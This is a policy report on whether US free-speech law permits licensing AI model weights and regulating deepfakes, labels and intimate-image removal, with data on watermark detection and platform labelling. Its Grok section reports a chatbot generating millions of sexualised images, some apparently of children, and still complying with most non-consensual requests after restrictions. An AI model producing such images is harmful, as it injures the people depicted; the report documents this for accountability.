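In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to publish encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code, which is the text programmers write, and a paper describing the method.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The judges found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). They did not rule on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, so the ruling is influential but not binding.

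In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government can still regulate code because of what it does if the regulation survives intermediate scrutiny. A year later, the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that programmers communicate through code, but found that the ban targeted what the program did.

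These cases gave rise to the slogan "code is speech", which another appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printing guns, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Krause thought the comparison with music failed because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can do a job without conveying anything. The publisher of the files lost because its complaint did not explain what they were or how people used them, so the court never decided whether they were speech.

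In August, the publisher asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's reply on 25 November and no decision by early December. Even if the justices take the case, they may not settle the status of code, because the petition by Blackman and Flores (2026) begins with a dispute over which court should have heard the case.

### Are weights speech?

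Krause's opinion tells judges to examine five things. No court has applied them to weights, but they would probably favour a researcher more than a company that simply offers a model for download:

| What judges examine | Weights posted for people to run | Weights published with a research paper |
|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Numbers for a machine | Numbers for a machine |
| Use | People load and run the model | Researchers inspect and alter it |
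| Who communicates with whom | Mainly the user with a computer | One researcher with others |
| Purpose | To perform tasks | To support or test a finding |
| Message | Hard to identify | The finding, although the paper may state it better |

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech because they serve mainly as instructions to a machine, and even a skilled engineer cannot read them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, but think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss. A licence that covered only weights would therefore be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that also covered code and papers.

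The opposing argument is that researchers learn from weights even though they cannot read them directly, just as scientists publish and study raw seismograph readings. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment warning that export controls on publishing weights could unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. Rozenshtein replies that people mostly use weights to run models, not to describe the world. He also quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's point that a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works. The First Amendment would cover every object if conveying information about itself were enough to make an object speech.

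A stronger argument relies on the rights of users. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, says that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is itself speech. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is not speech, and that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. But he notes that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. That reply would be weaker if the government also restricted hosted models, as it did with Fable 5 in June, or if no hosted model would help with a lawful subject.

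A safety rule could survive even if courts treated weights as speech. A rule based on what a model can do, such as break into computers, resembles the DVD law. A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon is legally riskier, because testers judge the text the model produces, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The Court did not require proof of an imminent attack.

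The government's reasons for a ban would also matter. One of CNAS's complaints is that Chinese models repeat the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Banning them for that reason would target a viewpoint, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. A ban based on the models' tested hacking ability would be much easier to defend.

### Licences and prior restraint

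A prior restraint stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards, and US courts presume it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

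Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, and courts allow it if the scheme has safeguards against censorship. Mark and Scher list four, each of which would be awkward to build into a weight licence:

| Safeguard | What a weight licence could do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Publish the grounds for refusal | Detailed weapons tests could help attackers |
| Prompt decision | Let the developer publish if officials miss a deadline | Thorough testing can take months |
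| Review by a judge | Give developers a fast appeal | Some evidence may be classified |
| Burden on the government | Make officials justify a refusal | Release-licence proposals expect developers to show that a model is safe |

The Supreme Court has not required these safeguards for content-neutral permits that regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, such as permits for events in a park. The government could argue that a weight licence is similar, but omitting the safeguards would be risky.

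If lawmakers built First Amendment protections into any licence for model weights, as Vagle proposed in October 2026, they would not have to guess how the courts will rule. Mark and Scher gave similar advice a year earlier. Clear rules and quick appeals would also help developers, so most of these protections would be worth including even if the courts turned out not to require them.

Shifting the burden of proof to officials would have a greater drawback. Developers could still have to submit test results, but officials would have to convince a judge that those results justified a refusal. If the evidence was uncertain, the developer could publish, and nobody could recall the weights if the model later proved dangerous. A licence with all four safeguards would therefore work best against dangers that tests can demonstrate, such as hacking ability, and less well against dangers that experts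 only suspect.

The current federal arrangements would be a poor model for a weight licence because the criteria are classified and the review framework, Conner found, was still unpublished in October. MLex describes Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June letter to Anthropic as a dispute about the limits of export and emergency-powers law, so the lawsuit may not produce a ruling on speech.

Congress could avoid much of the free-speech problem by giving officials no veto, as the Secure AI Development Act does. A developer could still object to that bill's 21-day wait, but officials could not use it to suppress a model indefinitely. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government little room for stricter rules. Mark and Scher expect that an agency would need new authority from Congress to run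 a licensing scheme.

### Deceptive election media

Courts have struck down some rules on synthetic media. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, banned deceptive AI-generated or altered election content in the 120 days before a vote and allowed satire only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr. Reagan, sued within days.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

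California could not win simply by showing that a video was false. The Supreme Court has never accepted that false statements as a class lose First Amendment protection, although some kinds, such as defamation, do. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains that the judge did not think AI justified departing from these principles.

A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down earlier the same month under Section 230, a federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what users post. He did not decide the free-speech question, according to Legal Newsline. The law's breadth would have been a problem anyway. *Court Enjoins California’s Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It’s Unconstitutional Censorship* (2024) notes that anyone could have demanded a removal, including a politician's supporters.

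One trial judge made these decisions, and they do not bind courts elsewhere. But they make legal trouble likely for similar laws that cover ordinary users. Texas's law is narrower because it requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election's result, though much political satire has the same aim.

### Labels

A law that makes people add a label compels speech, so courts ask how much the requirement burdens them. California's AB 2839 required a parody video to carry a disclaimer throughout, in text at least as large as the largest text in the video. A 2024 ruling, quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*, found this requirement unduly burdensome.

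A shorter or smaller label would be easier to defend, especially on paid advertising. Another California law requires candidates and political committees to disclose when their advertisements use AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), that law stayed in force after the 2024 injunction, though this does not mean a court had approved it.

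Rules requiring hidden watermarks and metadata should be safer still from free-speech challenges, because they leave the visible message alone and apply to the company that makes the generator. But a mark that identified the user could discourage anonymous political speech. California's AI Transparency Act requires information about the provider and the system, which carries less of that risk.

Disclosure duties on developers could also face free-speech challenges. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state laws forcing AI companies to publish information may violate the First Amendment, and call California an early test case. The same objection could apply to the safety frameworks and reports that SB 53 requires.

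### Intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Laws against sharing intimate images without consent have done much better in court. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's law in 2019, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld its state's law in 2020, even under strict scrutiny.

Those laws protected privacy, a rationale that fits forged images less well because a forgery reveals nothing true about the victim's body. The harm is closer to defamation, at least if viewers believe the image. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban covers forgeries only if they are realistic, which makes the ban easier to defend.

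The free-speech group FIRE compares the TAKE IT DOWN Act to a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002 because it covered too much lawful material. The comparison is limited because the ban covered even images that showed no real child, whereas the act protects identifiable people.

The Take It Down Act's removal duty is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than its criminal provision. Unlike the criminal provision, the duty has no exception for matters of public concern, and a platform must remove an image within 48 hours, before any judge has found it unlawful. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, argues that the act's ambiguous language and narrow exceptions could chill lawful speech, and proposes changes to help it survive a challenge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memo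 urging Congress to pass the bill, defends it as narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The act has two advantages over California's AB 2655. Only the person depicted, or someone acting for them, can request a removal, and Section 230 is less of an obstacle because Congress passed the act. Greeno concludes that Section 230 does not bar enforcement, even though the act conflicts with some of Section 230's purposes.

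No court appears to have ruled on whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty is constitutional, seven months after it took effect. Platforms have little reason to go to court over one image when they can delete it. A challenge might come from a platform facing a penalty or from the owner of a seized website. NCOSE campaigned for the act, and its *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* reports the first seizures of web domains under it. Taking a whole site offline can also remove lawful material, which could raise prior restraint concerns.

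### Which designs are likely to stand

For both weights and media, a law has better prospects if it targets a specific harm and leaves officials little room to judge opinions:

| Design | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of weights before release, without a veto | Fairly good | The developer can still publish |
| Weight licence based on dangerous capabilities, with all four safeguards | Uncertain but defensible | It targets function and limits officials' discretion |
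| Weight licence with secret criteria or no deadline | Poor if weights are speech | Officials could use it to censor |
| Ban on models because of their political views | Poor | It targets a viewpoint |
| Crime of publishing intimate images of a real person | Good for real images, fairly good for forgeries | It protects an identifiable victim |
| Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | Uncertain | Platforms may delete lawful images |
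| Hidden marks added by the generator | Fairly good | They leave the visible message alone |
| Broad ban on deceptive election media | Poor | It covers satire and political argument |

Precedents are firmer for synthetic-media laws than for weight licences, though some support such laws and others weigh against them. Whether a licence requirement for model weights would survive a free-speech challenge depends on analogies with encryption, DVDs and guns, and the Supreme Court has never decided when software counts as speech.

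xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban could bring the two subjects together. The state restricts a tool because of the pictures it can make, so the courts may have to decide whether this regulates a product's function or its users' expression.

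## What labels, watermarks and removal duties have achieved

A rule on synthetic media can survive a court challenge and still do little good. Marking works only if a generator adds the mark, the mark is still there when someone checks for it, and a platform or reader then acts on it. Removal duties work only if they reduce harm to victims, which is harder to measure than the number of images platforms delete. By December 2026, the technology for marking images was good, but platforms used it inconsistently. Most removal duties and tool bans were too new to have measurable results.

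### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several reasonable choices for its next word. A watermark influences those choices so that software with the right key can later find a pattern that readers cannot see.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described one of the simplest schemes. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, on a "green" list. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model will probably pick a green token if several tokens would fit, but if only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it picks that token whether it is green or not.

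To check a text, the detector rebuilds the green list for each token and counts the green tokens. It does not need access to the model. A person who has never seen the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while a watermarked model will use them more often. For T tokens, of which G are green, the score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The bottom line is the standard deviation, or how much that number normally varies. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance predicts 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90:

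z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.5

Kirchenbauer's team counted a text as watermarked if its z-score was above 4, a threshold expected to wrongly flag about three human texts in 100,000. They tested roughly 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary marked green at each step, and detected 98.4% of them. The misses were mainly predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised from human writing.

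Editing weakens the signal beyond the changed words themselves, because each change also spoils the list for the next word. If someone replaces a quarter of the words in the example at random, a token keeps its signal only if both it and the previous token survive, which happens 56% of the time (0.75²). The score then falls from 6.5 to about 3.7, just below the threshold. If each list depended on the previous four tokens, five in a row would have to survive, which happens only 24% of the time, and the score would fall to about 1.5.

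Schemes that look back more than one token are less likely to mistake human writing for watermarked text. With a one-token scheme, a phrase that a person repeats many times gets the same score each time, which can make the writing look watermarked. Watermarks are also easier to detect in longer passages. A passage four times as long has twice the score, so the one-token scheme would still detect an 800-token version of the example after the same editing.

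### Text watermarks in use

Google's SynthID-Text generally uses the previous four tokens to give the candidate words hidden scores, instead of using a green list. It then chooses a word by comparing those scores over several rounds. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing such systems under the EU's AI Act, reports that Google tried it on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant drop in users' ratings.

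Anthropic is adding a version of SynthID-Text to Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark's key can show only that Claude was probably involved in a text, not that a human or another company's model wrote it. Short passages, facts and computer code carry less of the watermark because they leave the model fewer choices.

OpenAI has published weaker results for its own text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It catches 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

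Those rates matter most when someone uses a detector to accuse people. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short essays, 100 of which students copied from a watermarked model. The detector would catch 80 of the copied essays and wrongly flag nine of the other 900. If the students had changed a quarter of the words, it would catch only 17 copied essays and still wrongly flag nine others, so about a third of the accusations would be false.

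*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports even worse results for three text watermarks from a research toolkit. After paraphrasing, the toolkit's version of SynthID missed 58 of the 59 watermarked texts it had first detected. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts as watermarked, including a standard typing-test sentence. But it had detected only about 20% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, so its settings were probably much weaker than those of Google's live system, and the test is a poor guide to how well Gemini's watermark works. It is still a good reason not to rely on a watermark alone in court.

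Average error rates also guarantee little about a particular document, since a model has far more choice of words in a poem than in a list of chemical properties. *Watermarking* therefore proposes calibrating detectors separately for different conditions, with one limit on how often they wrongly attribute a text to a model and another on how often they wrongly rule the model out. Auditors could then check detectors against specific limits under Article 50.

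Another complaint is that the marks do not match what people want to know. Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread, which the law exempts, while a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a visible label. Anthropic replies that a lightly corrected text contains few words that Claude chose, so the mark is often too faint to detect. The problem is therefore small for proofreading but not for heavy editing, because the detector cannot tell text Claude wrote from text it substantially revised.

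### Watermarks and signed records for images

An image can hold a far larger hidden signal than a paragraph can. Google's SynthID for images uses two neural networks. One makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished image, and the other looks for those changes later. The same system works with any generator because the mark is added after the image is made.

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, tested the version of the watermark that Google offers to other companies. They took 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression and colour adjustments. The detector found 99.98% of marked images when set to flag 0.1% of unmarked ones by mistake. It found 99.72% when every change was as severe as the test allowed. The best of the other systems they tested found 90.6%, and 83.4% under the most severe changes.

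The developers ran this test on their own product, and it covers ordinary handling of images, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal's team at Google DeepMind considers perfect security impossible and tries to make attacks difficult and expensive. The team also says work remains on open models, where users can usually leave the mark out.

Even a 0.1% error rate could be too high for a large platform. A platform that checked 100 million real photographs a day would wrongly label 100,000 of them as AI-generated. It can set a stricter threshold to reduce these errors, but it will then miss more marked images.

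A small outside test of SynthID detection found no false alarms. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes checking 200 real images and 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X. The checker found SynthID in none of the real images, a result that would not be surprising even if it wrongly flagged 1% of real images on average. It found the watermark in 36 of the 200 AI images. OpenAI was only starting to add SynthID at the time, and all 36 were among the 55 images posted on or after 25 April. A missing watermark may therefore mean only that the image predates its generator's use of watermarks.

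Signed provenance metadata records how a file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera or AI program that makes a file writes the record and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Editing software can add further entries. Anyone can then check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed record. Google (2025) compares this with the digital signatures that protect online payments.

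Such a record can contain much more detail than a watermark, including the camera model or the name of the AI system, but it is much easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot of a picture can remove the metadata. OpenAI uses both methods so that a watermark may remain when the metadata is lost. If its public checking tool finds neither, the tool reports no conclusion about where the picture came from.

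A valid record can show that a particular camera took a photograph, but not that the scene was genuine or that the caption is true.

### Who adds marks

Large companies have adopted these tools quickly. Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Nvidia, OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs had adopted SynthID or were doing so, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photographs in its standard camera app, and Google planned to do the same for video on recent Pixel phones.

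European law has so far had its clearest effect on text watermarking. Anthropic and OpenAI both give compliance with the AI Act as their reason for watermarking text. Anthropic is starting with new models and applying the watermark worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the mark to Europe. OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers opt in. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's transparency code by August, and Information Age lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that accepted it.

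Some users worried that the rules would make AI writing worse, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected this claim. The claim also conflicts with the results of the Gemini trial.

A mark is of little use to a journalist or a voter who cannot check for it. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detection tools from thirteen companies. It found tools from six and fooled all but one of them. Anthropic had promised a detection service but was still working out the details, and OpenAI was giving researchers access to its text detector first. Companies have a reason to restrict access, since people could use a public detector to test whether they have removed a mark, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the detectors' error rates.

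### How often platforms show a label

Most people will never use a detector, so marking mainly helps them if the platform reads the mark and shows a label. In 2025, Indicator tested whether platforms do this by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five of them. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Google and Meta often missed material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

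In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the previous test. Results varied by generator, upload device and platform. Meta's AI app, for instance, did not appear to add C2PA records, although Meta helps to run the group behind the standard. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The technology can therefore work from generation to labelling when both the AI developer and the platform use it.

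If a generator marks 80% of its output, 80% of those marks survive the upload and the platform shows a label for 80% of the surviving marks, viewers see a label on only 51% of the material (0.8³). A law that covers only one of these steps cannot raise that share by much if the others remain weak.

Indicator used mainstream generators and did not try to hide anything, so platforms would probably do worse against deceptive users than they did in its test. Both tests took place before the EU's marking duty and California's law applied, so they are a useful baseline for judging those laws.

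AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, looked at posts that came up in searches on TikTok and Instagram. About half of the top TikTok results with AI imagery had a label, compared with three of only 13 on Instagram. TikTok users who disclosed AI content themselves often did so in a long list of hashtags, where few viewers would notice.

Viewers rarely act on the labels they see. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook. They clicked or otherwise acted on the label for only about 6 million items across all of Meta's apps, less than 2% of the Facebook total. People may have read labels without clicking on them, so these figures are a poor measure of the labels' influence.

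### Do labels change what people believe?

When fact-checkers mark a post as false, people generally believe and share it less, including many who think the fact-checkers are biased. An AI label indicates only how a picture was made, so it can appear on a picture that illustrates a true story and be absent from a real photograph with a false caption.

In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. AI labels can therefore make people more careful, but they also reduce trust in accurate material. The experiments used text, so labels on realistic videos could have a different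 effect.

Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because people assume that anything without a label has been checked. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues measured this "implied truth effect" in a 2020 study of news headlines. Participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. Participants who saw warnings on some of the false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the other false headlines.

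These figures make it possible to estimate how many fakes a platform must label to do more good than harm. If s is the share of false items with a warning, overall sharing falls when:

16.1s + 36.2(1 − s) < 29.8, which means s > 0.32

In Indicator's March test, Instagram was well below that level and LinkedIn and Pinterest were well above it. The comparison is only suggestive, because Pennycook's warnings told people that a story was false and AI labels do not. People might also hardly notice labels on a platform that has very few, which would make the effect on unlabelled posts smaller. But the estimate shows why a regulator should care how much a platform labels, not only whether it has a labelling policy.

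Pennycook's team also tried marking the true headlines as verified. Willingness to share the unmarked false ones then fell to 26.9%, because a missing mark no longer suggested that a story was true. This supports having cameras sign genuine photographs. Signing would work less well while most cameras lack the feature, since people would have reason to doubt millions of genuine but unsigned photographs.

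### Enforcement of the 48-hour rule

The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect on 19 May 2026. The week before, the Federal Trade Commission reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and other companies of the duty (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them.

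The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In the letters, which it based on a template, the FTC said that the sites appeared to lack a process for removal requests, but that this was not a formal finding.

These steps and the first seizures of web domains show that the authorities are using the law, but they provide little evidence of how well platforms comply. Measuring compliance would require the number of valid requests, the share that platforms met within 48 hours and how often the same image reappeared. Platforms could collect much of this data. The FTC (2026) suggests that they give each request a number and keep the victim informed of its progress, which would leave a record for investigators.

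Even full compliance would help some victims much more than others. Suppose an image gets half of its total views on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on. If the victim reports it immediately and the platform waits until the two-day deadline, removal prevents only a quarter of the views, or an eighth if the victim takes a day to find it. If an image is instead viewed at a low, steady rate for years, removal after two days prevents nearly all of its views. The duty would therefore probably help most with images that stay on a site or keep turning up in searches for the victim's name, and less with a fake that spreads through a school in an afternoon.

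### Grok and the nudification tools

The Grok episode shows how fast visible abuse can grow and shrink when one company controls the tool. Using a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days from late December 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January X limited its image feature to paying users, and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

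When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the changes, its public account on X produced far fewer sexualised images, but the separate chatbot still produced them for 45 of the reporters' first 55 requests, even when they said that the person had not consented. Counting only public posts would have made the problem look nearly solved.

The fall also came before the 48-hour duty or the EU's nudification ban applied, so it can't be credited to either. Publicity and pressure under older laws probably contributed. British and EU regulators opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Masnick and colleagues report that by July 2026 xAI was facing several lawsuits over such images and had sued a user over abuse material made with Grok.

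Removals by other companies show a similar pattern. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Within weeks, the news site 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Researchers had earlier counted almost 35,000 variants on the two sites, so the ban probably made many of the models harder for casual users to find, but it did not affect copies people had already saved.

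App stores have long had rules against sexual exploitation but have not enforced them consistently. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 after the group contacted it, and Google suspended several. Apple and Google could evidently have acted sooner, since an outside group found the apps by searching for them.

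The new bans on nudification tools have had almost no time to work. Minnesota's was in force for two months before an appeals court put it on hold. The EU's began on 2 December 2026, the same day as the marking duty for older AI systems. Regulators could first check whether nudification apps disappear from European app stores and search results, but they would also need to test whether the apps remain available on websites elsewhere.

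China has had a year more experience with mandatory labels, but most of the published figures are counts of enforcement actions. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had taken action against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Nobody can judge compliance from these numbers without knowing how much unlabelled material users posted. A fall in removals could mean that more people were using labels or that officials were looking less hard.

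### Fewer images or less harm

The number of images online can change without a matching change in the harm they cause. If a platform deletes 90% of the fake nudes on its site but the rest circulate among the victims' classmates, most of the distress may remain. Conversely, removing one picture that appears whenever an employer searches for a woman's name might help more than removing thousands that almost nobody sees.

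Measures of visible supply also miss images that people keep or send privately. A ban on nudification apps could reduce the number of such images by making the apps harder to find, but platforms' removal figures would not show the change. The best evidence would come from repeated surveys asking people whether someone had made or shared a fake of them, how long it stayed online and what happened afterwards. Researchers could compare places that adopted a ban with similar places that did not, although apps that work across borders would make any difference harder to detect.

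For election fakes and fraud, the relevant outcomes would be false beliefs and stolen money. Labels may reach a voter who scrolls past a marked video, but not the target of a fraud like the one at Arup. A fall in complaints to the FTC would also be hard to interpret, because platforms may be removing images promptly or victims may have stopped expecting a complaint to help.
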